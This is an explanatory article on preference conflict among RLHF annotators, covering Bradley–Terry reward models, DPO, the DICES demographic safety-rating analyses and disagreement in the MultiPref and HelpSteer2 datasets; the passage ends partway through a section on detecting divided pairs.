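# Preference conflict between annotators in RLHF datasets: detecting it from demographic metadata, and what a single reward model loses

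## How individual choices become one reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. These people, known as annotators, compare two or more responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it gives any response a single score, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. OpenAI and Anthropic both built their early assistants this way.

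Annotators often want different things from the same answer. One may prefer a short reply and another a thorough one, or they may disagree about whether a chatbot should take a side in a moral dispute. Preference conflict exists when annotators, or groups of them, reliably prefer opposite responses to the same prompt. Developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one reward score to them. Detecting the conflict afterwards depends on what the dataset records about who made each choice.

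### Collecting the labels

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many chatbots. Asked who the South African president is, the model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, and that choice is one label.

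*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic had crowd workers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply or, when their job was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. They also rated how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest rating and treated the rest as either/or choices of equal weight, so the data contained no ties. At an early stage, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data.

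OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

### Fitting the score

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it under the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores, r₁ and r₂:

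P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The gap between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance.

For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all labels. Liu and Shi point out in their survey that, with a linear final layer, this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, adding ten points to every response leaves it unchanged, so OpenAI's team had to set the zero point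 by hand.

If many annotators judge the same pair and a share p of them choose response 1, the average loss is lowest when the model's probability for that choice equals p. This puts the score gap at ln(p / (1 − p)), which depends only on p and is therefore the same whichever annotators chose response 1.

### Training the chatbot, with or without a reward model

In the reinforcement learning step, the chatbot generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses with high scores. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the scores are trustworthy only for text similar to what the reward model was trained on. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's response probabilities have moved, so a small β lets them move a long way.

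This objective has an exact solution. The best chatbot gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the equation round. If scores determine the chatbot's probabilities, then the probabilities also determine the scores, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one response is compared with another. They put the result into the Bradley–Terry loss:

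loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the chatbot's probability for a response, π₀ is the starting model's, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can minimise this loss on the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method, DPO, still assumes one set of scores for everybody, now implicit in the chatbot. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved that when annotators differ, DPO does not maximise their average reward and ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others on average.

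### Why two labels disagree

Two annotators may choose differently between the same pair of answers for several reasons. One may have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong answer, reading too quickly, or believing that Jacob Zuma was still in office. Both may be indifferent and pick at random because they have to choose. They may have interpreted the prompt or the instructions differently, and so judged the answers against different questions. Or they may have understood the task the same way but want different answers because their tastes or values conflict.

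Careless error and indifference produce label noise, variation that would not recur if the same people judged again with care. Such noise is common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same response pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent on choices they had first marked "slightly better". The sample was small and covered one kind of task, but Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a similar result in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator disagreement. Across four language tasks, annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time.

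Noise explains only part of the disagreement between annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) statistically split the variation in one set of labels and found that stable differences between annotators, and pairs of annotators who consistently agreed or clashed, accounted for more of it than the difficulty of the items. Disagreement can also come from the question itself. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately. Presumably some annotators took the overall question to be mainly about helpfulness and others mainly about safety, although a person might also put safety first out of conviction.

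The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) recommends quality control when annotators make mistakes, clearer wording when instructions are ambiguous, and deliberation about whose view to follow when values differ. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) instead prescribes better instructions for both ambiguity and subjective disagreement. Better instructions will raise agreement, but partly because whoever writes them has settled the conflict. Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and value differences are hard to separate, since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values.

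### Two groups and one score

Suppose annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Group A gives 70% of the labels and prefers response 1 in 80% of them, while group B gives the other 30% and prefers response 1 in 20%. The pooled share for response 1 is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so a reward model trained on all the labels, without annotator identities, learns a score gap of ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49. Models fitted to each group separately would have gaps of +1.39 for A and −1.39 for B. The pooled gap represents a mild preference for response 1 that neither group has.

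The reward model now predicts that annotators will choose response 1. This prediction matches 80% of group A's labels and 20% of group B's, but the overall accuracy of 62% does not show this difference.

Training can then make the chatbot almost always produce a response that only a modest majority prefers. If the starting model gives both responses equal probability and β is 1, the trained chatbot produces response 1 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds in favor of response 1 are more than 130 to 1, so users in group B almost always get the response they dislike. The theory behind MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains for the worst-off group, gives a lower bound on what such a minority loses.

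Quite different populations would have produced the same score. There might be no groups, with every annotator leaning weakly towards response 1 and choosing it in 62% of judgments. Or 24% of annotators might firmly prefer response 1 while the other 76% have no preference and choose at random. Half of the random choices, 38% of all labels, would go to response 1, bringing its total to 62% again. Serving response 1 to everybody is reasonable in both cases.

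Anthropic's researchers found that, on helpfulness data, the reward model's predicted probabilities closely matched how often crowd workers chose each response. This calibration check cannot distinguish the three populations, because a prediction of 62% would pass it in all of them.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved the general point. Anonymous either/or labels on a pair reveal the pooled share and nothing more about where the disagreement comes from. Lasting differences between people, momentary noise and hidden indifference can all lie behind the same number, and a larger sample does not separate them. Two changes to the data collection do. Asking the same annotator twice exposes lasting differences, and offering a "no preference" option exposes indifference. Their formulas, applied to the three populations, give these figures:

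| Population | Labels for response 1 | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with their own earlier choice | Choose "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B in conflict | 62% | 47% | 32% | 0% |
| One weak shared preference | 62% | 47% | 47% | 0% |
| 24% prefer response 1, 76% indifferent | 62% | 47% | 38% | 76% |

When annotators share a weak preference, two annotators disagree with each other no more often than one annotator's first and second labels disagree. With groups A and B, these two rates differ by 15 points. They also differ by nine points in the indifferent population, although nobody in it prefers response 2, because some people in it consistently care which response is chosen and others consistently don't. The "no preference" option is needed to show that this gap is not preference conflict. The proof also assumes that annotators judge the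 responses afresh the second time. Those who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more decided than they are.

Strong assumptions can sometimes replace the missing data. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports a toy experiment in which a model built on the correct assumption of two annotators recovered both sets of preferences without data on who had given which label. With real annotators, nobody knows how many types there are or how each type chooses.

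### What annotator metadata can reveal

Annotator metadata is whatever a dataset records about who gave a label. The simplest kind is a persistent ID, a code that links all labels from one person. It lets researchers compare repeated judgments, spot annotators who contradict themselves, and see whether the same people keep choosing against the majority. Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous labels are not enough, in general, to determine which response has the highest average reward across types of user, but that pairs of labels from the same person are enough for an approximate correction to DPO. They tested the correction on simulated user types. An ID does not show why a pattern occurs, since an annotator who always misreads the instructions is as consistent as one with a firm conviction.

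Developers can use demographic traits such as age, gender or country to see whether opposite choices cluster in recognisable groups, check who is missing from the annotator pool, or give a small group more weight. But these traits are a poor guide to individuals. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring a person's labels from group membership, and report that demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks. Comparing groups will not reveal a conflict unrelated to any recorded trait, say between people who like long answers and people who like short ones. Groups may also choose differently because they read the prompt differently.

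An annotator's stated values, such as their answer to a question about how chatbots should behave, come closer than demographics to the reason for a choice. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. But people don't reliably report how they decide, as Oesterling and colleagues note, and a general statement may have little bearing on a specific prompt.

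An annotator's ID, traits and stated values don't show whether the annotator was indifferent between a particular pair of responses. Detecting indifference requires a tie option or a rating of preference strength. Anthropic's team discarded the comparisons with the weakest ratings before training.

### How early projects read their agreement rates

The first RLHF projects on language models treated disagreement mostly as a question of label quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Ziegler and colleagues, choosing among four responses, agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with their paid labellers only 38% or 46%, depending on the task, where chance agreement would be 25%. The next project, on summaries, gave labellers detailed instructions, feedback and a direct way to contact the researchers. Researchers and labellers agreed 77% of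 the time, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI reported that its training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and called this "quite high". Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowd workers and called it "poor". The two figures are not directly comparable because only Anthropic's measures agreement with researchers. OpenAI had also selected its labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers, while Anthropic did not filter its workers on agreement and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the poor agreement.

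Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, traces this contrast to different ideas of what annotators are for. OpenAI used annotators to extend the designers' judgment to new cases, and on that view disagreement is noise. Anthropic treated them as independent evidence about what is helpful or harmful. Checking for agreement makes sense when a question has a correct answer. Coyne argues that if annotators are there to represent a population, we shouldn't expect high agreement, and screening for it defeats the purpose.

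Later engineers mostly treated disagreement as noise. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cited the 63% and 72.6% figures as evidence of "incorrect and ambiguous" labels. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, and for about a quarter of the pairs, the models' average score was higher for the rejected response. Accuracy on held-out data improved when they flipped the labels that conflicted most strongly with the models' scores. Many of those labels were surely mistakes, but in the two-group example, group B's votes for response 2 also conflict with the pooled score, and this kind of procedure can't distinguish them from mistakes.

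OpenAI's team listed as a limitation of InstructGPT that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group. They also acknowledged that, to save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so they could not see which of these their contractors would have disagreed on.

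## DICES: many annotators judging the same conversations

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one annotator each, whereas each conversation in DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) had many. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a part of the dataset called DICES-350, for which 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations and then reported their gender, age group and race or ethnicity.

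DICES-350 contains no preference labels because its annotators rated safety instead of choosing between two responses. Its design is still the clearest for detecting group conflict. Every annotator judged every conversation, so a difference between two groups cannot come from one receiving harder items. Most groups also have enough members for measuring disagreement within them.

### The conversations and the annotators

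The conversations come from a collection of 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, so they provide little evidence about disagreement over ordinary requests. Each has at most five turns, and the annotators judged the chatbot's last reply. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The overall rating was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" otherwise. Just over 60% of these ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

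Under this rule, an annotator who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions, at random, will rate about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe, because 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15. Two annotators can also rate the same reply unsafe for unrelated reasons.

Aroyo and colleagues aimed for 120 annotators, ten in each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They recruited 123 and later removed 19 for low-quality work. The remaining 104 were 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine (Latino or Latina), 21 Asian and 13 multiracial annotators. The age groups were uneven, with nearly half of the annotators in the youngest. A companion set, DICES-990, has 990 conversations and annotators from both India and the United States, but each annotator saw only some of the conversations.

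In one DICES-350 conversation, the user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) reports that 61 annotators rated the reply unsafe and 35 rated it safe. Among Black annotators, 70% rated it unsafe, compared with 36% of White annotators. A project with three annotators per conversation could have recorded either verdict, depending on which three it asked.

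### Agreement within a group and across groups

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure for checking whether a group of annotators has a shared view of its own. A gap between groups' ratings of one conversation isn't enough to show this, because the gap may be due to chance and a group's members may disagree with each other as much as with everyone else.

They start with agreement within the group. For every pair of members, they count how often the two gave different ratings to the same conversation, then compare this with the disagreement expected if each person's ratings had fallen on the conversations at random. The result is Krippendorff's alpha:

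alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Correcting for chance matters because annotators who rate nearly everything safe will often agree even if they haven't read the conversations.

Next they calculate agreement across groups in a similar way, using pairs with one person inside the group and one outside it. Dividing the two figures gives the group association index:

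index = agreement within the group / agreement across groups

An index of 1 means that members of a group agree with each other only as much as they agree with outsiders. An index above 1 suggests a shared outlook. Below 1, members agree more with outsiders than with each other, so the demographic category probably combines people with different views. Low agreement within a group is not informative by itself, because a confusing task lowers agreement for everyone.

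### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test shows how large a difference could arise by chance. Suppose eight annotators, four in group A and four in group B, judge one conversation. Everyone in A rates it unsafe and everyone in B rates it safe. If group membership had nothing to do with the answers, the four "unsafe" ratings would be equally likely to come from any four of the eight people. There are 70 ways to choose four people from eight, and two of them produce a perfect split, with the "unsafe" ratings coming either from all of A or from all of B. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this sharp by chance, is 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

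With two annotators in each group, there are only six ways to choose who gave the two "unsafe" ratings, and two of them split the ratings exactly by group, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/6, or 0.33. With two annotators in one group and three in the other, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1. Aroyo and colleagues put the usual number of annotators per item at three to five, so most datasets have too few ratings to establish a group conflict over any single item, even when the groups disagree completely.

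Researchers can only test for conflict across many such items. If four new people judge each item, two from each group, chance produces a perfect split between the groups on one item a third of the time, and on three items 1/27 of the time, or about 0.04. Three perfect splits would be evidence that the groups differ on at least one of the three items, but wouldn't show which.

Extra items help much less if the same four people judge them all. A strict annotator is strict on every item, so a valid test has to keep each person's answers together when reassigning people to groups, and there are still only six ways to assign four people to two groups of two. For DICES-350, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly reassigned the demographic profiles among the 104 annotators at random, kept each person's 350 ratings together, and recalculated the agreement figures. Treating the 36,400 ratings as independent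 would have greatly exaggerated the evidence.

They also applied the method to D3, a dataset of social media posts that people in eight world regions rated for offensiveness. A post might have only three annotators from a given region, but the dataset had 4,554 posts and 4,309 annotators in all. Agreement among North Americans was 0.143, compared with 0.110 between them and everyone else, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Having few annotators from each group per post is therefore workable for finding general patterns when there are many annotators overall.

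Even the overlap in DICES-350 gives limited evidence about any one conversation. In the lynching example, 16 of 23 Black and 9 of 25 White annotators rated the reply unsafe. Randomly shuffling the race labels among these 48 people produces a gap at least this wide about 2.5% of the time. That would pass the usual 5% cut-off if someone had chosen this conversation in advance, but testing all 350 conversations at that cut-off should produce about 17 false alarms.

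### Testing many groups at once

The same problem arises when researchers test many traits. If none of 20 groups differs from the rest and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will be significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps false positives rare but misses many real differences.

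Prabhakaran and colleagues used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit of 0.05 × k / (number of tests). The largest p-value that meets its limit passes, along with all smaller ones. With 20 tests, the result of 0.03 from the eight-annotator example would pass only if at least 11 other results were also small.

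On DICES-350, neither age nor gender alone produced a significant difference in agreement. Combinations of race and gender did:

| Group | Annotators | Agreement within | Agreement across | Index | Is the index significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 | Yes, after correction |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 | Only before correction |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 | Only before correction |
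| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 | Only before correction |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 | Only before correction |
| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.312 | No |

White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", and were unusually consistent about it. Their agreement with everyone else was not unusually low, so the high index reflects a shared outlook rather than opposition to other groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues came closer to measuring conflict when they compared the most common rating within each group. On this measure, White annotators agreed with everyone else at 0.552, which remained significantly low after correction. The figure for men and women was 0.800.

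Multiracial women had the lowest index, but there were only four of them, and random groups of four often score as low. Even a design with more than 100 annotators per conversation can have too few people with the combinations of traits where differences appear.

Across 20 groups and seven measures, 32 of the 140 results passed the 0.05 cut-off before correction and six passed afterwards. Chance alone would account for about 14 of the 32, rather than seven (5% of 140), because the researchers counted only shuffles in the direction of the observed difference, whichever direction that was. The tests also overlap heavily, since all seven measures use the same ratings. The six results that passed after correction, four of them about White men, deserve much more weight than the rest.

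Pooling annotators can hide such differences from developers who want to replace them with a language model. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test that replaces one human rating per item with a model's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. They warn that a model can pass the test on the pooled annotators and still disagree with a smaller group. They suggest running the test separately within each group when the model should match all of them.

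### Separating strict people from strict groups

The agreement index does not show which way a group leans. Homan and colleagues approached this with a Bayesian multilevel model, which they fitted to DICES-350 and DICES-990 together: 101,286 overall ratings from 252 people. In simplified form, the model gives each rating an underlying level of concern:

concern = conversation + annotator + traits + combinations of traits + random variation

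The conversation term measures how alarming people generally find a conversation, and the annotator term measures how strict a person is beyond what their traits predict. A total above 1.36 means "unsafe", one between 1.11 and 1.36 means "unsure", and anything lower means "safe". Other terms account for differences between the three rounds of data collection, of which DICES-350 was the last. The Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values for each effect, with their probabilities.

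The combination terms let gender have a different effect in each racial group. Among White annotators, being a woman raised concern by 0.20, though the plausible range included zero. Among East Asian annotators the effect of being a woman was lower by 0.78, with a 95% range of 0.13 to 1.46, which reversed its direction. Adding up the published coefficients gives these approximate chances of an "unsafe" rating in DICES-350, for a typical conversation and a typical college-educated annotator:

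| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 16% | 21% |
| East Asian | 34% | 16% |
| Black | 25% | 24% |
| Latine | 24% | 27% |

Comparing all men with all women would hide most of these differences, because they partly cancel. The paper's summary is that East Asian women are less likely than White annotators to report a conversation as unsafe, but the coefficients clearly support this only in the first round of DICES-990. In DICES-350, East Asian women were about as likely as White men to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian men stood out.

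Younger annotators flagged more conversations than older ones. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the coefficients and discussion both support this result. It is compatible with the finding that age made no difference to agreement in DICES-350, since members of a stricter group can disagree with each other as much as members of a more lenient one.

Traits still leave much of the variation between individuals unexplained. Traits and the round of data collection together accounted for 28% of the variation in the model without combinations of traits and 30% in the model with them. Adding terms for individual annotators and conversations brought both figures to 60%. Homan and colleagues concede that the two models had "roughly the same predictive power", but argue that the combinations are worth including because they show how traits interact.

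Some researchers hope that multilevel models remove the need to correct for multiple tests, because they pull uncertain estimates towards the average. *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* cautions that this depends on assumptions that are likely to fail. It would offer little protection here anyway, because Homan and colleagues' model pulls the annotator and conversation terms towards the average but barely constrains the dozens of terms for trait combinations. Indigenous annotators without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White annotators to report content as unsafe. The plausible range runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and there were only ten Indigenous annotators at any level of education, so this result is worth following up with more people.

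Annotators can differ in strictness without having conflicting preferences. Two people can agree on which of two replies is more harmful even if only one of them would call the milder reply unsafe. They are likely to choose differently when the safer reply is less useful, for instance when a strict annotator prefers a refusal and a lenient one prefers a full answer. DICES annotators never had to make that choice, so their ratings show where such conflicts are likely but don't measure how often they occur.

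### The price of overlap

When money is short, Homan and colleagues recommend having more annotators judge fewer conversations. For DICES-350, 123 annotators each judged 350 whole conversations. The same 43,050 judgments could have covered 14,350 conversations with three annotators each. At the median of two minutes per conversation, each annotator had nearly 12 hours of work.

Research on comparing AI systems gives mixed advice on whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many documents twice. Simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) favoured more ratings per item on two measures and more items on a third. *With Little Power Comes Great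 Responsibility* (2020) found that a common design, with three annotators and 100 items, will often miss differences between two systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These studies compare systems to find which is better, and differences between annotators mostly make that harder. A project looking for group conflict needs to estimate those differences, which for a particular item requires several annotators from each group. *Whose View of Safety?* describes DIVE, a dataset that applies a similar high-overlap design to 1,000 prompts for image generators, and also reports significant differences between demographic groups. Aroyo and colleagues leave open how few annotators a project could use and still detect such differences.

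### Low quality or genuine dissent

All the DICES-350 results above exclude the 19 people Aroyo and colleagues removed for low-quality work. Their paper gives two examples of such work: finishing suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer preprint, adds that the researchers also flagged people who disagreed with other annotators unusually often. They then inspected each flagged person's answers by hand before removing anyone.

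The manual check reduces the risk of discarding sincere dissenters but does not eliminate it, because holding a rare opinion was a reason for suspicion. The same-label rule also risks discarding sincere raters. Someone who rates all 350 conversations safe has probably stopped reading, but a person with very permissive views could give nearly the same ratings.

The researchers removed 14 of 61 men but only five of 62 women, according to the counts before and after filtering. They removed six of 29 Black annotators, five of 30 White, five of 26 Asian, three of 16 multiracial and none of the 22 Latine annotators. Carelessness may have been more common in some groups. But if some of the 19 were sincere, removing them made their groups look more united than they were. The filter cannot explain the relatively high agreement among Latine annotators, since it removed none of them. Repeating the analysis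 with all 123 people would show how much the other results depend on the filter.

In-house safety specialists also rated the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In most of these cases, the specialists rated the conversation unsafe and the crowd's majority rated it safe.

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated sincere disagreement from annotator error, poor task design and low-quality items. Each person judged each conversation only once, so the dataset cannot show how often people would contradict themselves. Demographic patterns help somewhat, because random slips should not correlate with race and gender, but misunderstandings can. Homan and colleagues suggest that South Asian women, most of them in India, may have lacked the cultural context for some of the conversations on which they disagreed most with other annotators.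 A permutation test would show this as a group difference even if a sentence of explanation would have resolved it.

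## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: disagreement without demographic records

DICES links every rating to its annotator's background but contains no comparisons between responses. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain several people's comparisons of each pair of responses, with almost no information about the annotators. Both datasets first appeared with one combined result per pair. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual labels and studied the pairs on which annotators disagreed.

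MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs, each labeled by four annotators. They marked one response as significantly or slightly better, or called a tie. The 189 annotators judged about 225 pairs each. The project asked about their education only to decide whether they qualified for the work.

For HelpSteer2's 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, treating a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

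### How HelpSteer2 lost its dissenters

The original release of HelpSteer2 contained little disagreement because its developers had removed it. Three annotators scored each response, and two more joined if the scores were more than two points apart. The developers then kept the three scores that agreed best (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). If the first three annotators gave a response 5, 5 and 1, and the next two gave it 5 and 1, the published record would contain only the three 5s, although two of the five annotators had rated it very poorly.

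The company that supplied the annotators also removed work by people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the developers dropped about 10% of the samples, whose remaining scores were still too far apart. In total, filtering discarded about half of all annotations. Chance-corrected agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, partly because of clearer guidelines. The developers acknowledged that differences could come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", but wanted cleaner data for training.

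### How often annotators disagreed

Zhang and colleagues define preferences as diverging when annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

A pair still counts as agreed when some annotators call a tie, as long as everyone else prefers the same response. Much apparent disagreement is of this kind. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of the cases where two of them differed, one called a tie and the other chose a response. When two people both chose a response, they usually chose the same one.

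The definition is still broader than preference conflict, since one strong preference and one slight preference in the other direction are enough to meet it. Pairs whose annotators had significant preferences on both sides are better candidates for real conflict, and the held-out test sets contain 74 of these among 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 among 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%).

The 39% and 24% are not directly comparable either. A pair is more likely to show disagreement when more people annotate it. If one person in five prefers response 2, three annotators will split on 48% of such pairs and four annotators on 59%. The two projects also asked different questions, and MultiPref included more prompts about unsafe requests.

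### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement. A pair could have several causes, so the causes' shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | Example of a divided pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
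|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other acts the part | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 words on whether gold or silver makes the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
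| Style | Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Rejecting or answering a question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Helping or not with a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Two ways of objecting to a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
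| Errors | Mistakes in the responses | Two different wrong algorithms for a mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and format and underspecified prompts are also frequent causes. The samples are small, so a share of 20% could easily be off by eight to eleven points, but verbosity leads by a wide margin. The causes also depend on the prompts. More than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, and these seldom provoked a refusal. Some of MultiPref's prompts came from Anthropic's collection of harmful requests.

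These results limit what demographic metadata could explain. Race and gender were associated with different safety ratings in DICES, but disputes about safety make up a minority of MultiPref's divided pairs and are almost absent from HelpSteer2's. Demographic traits could explain disagreement about length or layout only if preferences about them differ between groups. They might differ, for example if people reading in a second language prefer shorter answers, but two annotators of the same age, sex and nationality can easily disagree about bullet points. When a prompt is underspecified, the annotator's choice may depend on a passing guess about what the user meant.

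Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections" rather than annotator error. Their method cannot fully support this conclusion. They inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, without asking the annotators, and their list has no category for inattentive annotators, since the "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses. If an annotator clicked at random on a pair whose responses differed greatly in length, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to verbosity.

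### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, using either the majority's choice for each pair or every individual label, and tested them on new pairs. The table gives the average probability that a model assigned to the response it scored higher, so 0.5 would mean no preference. Agreed pairs are those where nobody rejected the majority's choice.

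| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

The MultiPref model trained on majority labels gave the winning response a slightly higher probability in divided pairs (0.798) than in agreed ones (0.786). These probabilities correspond to score gaps of about 1.4 and 1.3. The chatbot's training uses only these scores, so it pushes the chatbot about as hard towards the winner of a divided pair as towards a response that nobody opposed.

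Training on all the labels lowered the model's confidence on every kind of pair. When annotators split three to one, the ideal probability is 0.75, and when they split evenly it is 0.5. When they all choose the same response, it should be close to 1. The MultiPref model gave about 0.67 to both agreed and divided pairs, so its probabilities don't distinguish the two. That value may be reasonable for a divided pair, but it is far too low for an agreed one.

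Comparing a model's average confidence with its overall accuracy would not reveal this fault. The model trained on all of MultiPref's labels gave its preferred responses an average probability of 0.647 and correctly predicted 64.8% of individual choices. Training on majority labels did make the model overconfident, with an average probability of 0.762 but only 66.3% of choices predicted correctly.

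The Bradley–Terry formula allows a reward model to score two responses almost equally when annotators are divided. The models' predictions were less confident for pairs that most annotators called a tie, probably because those responses were similar. Responses that divide annotators often differ visibly in length or layout, and a model that has learned that most people like longer answers will still favour the longer one.

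### Spotting divided pairs

If developers could identify divided pairs without paying several people to judge each one, they could remove those pairs from training or treat them separately. Zhang and colleagues measured how well reward models do this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that, given one strongly divided pair and one other pair chosen at random, the method picks out the divided one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

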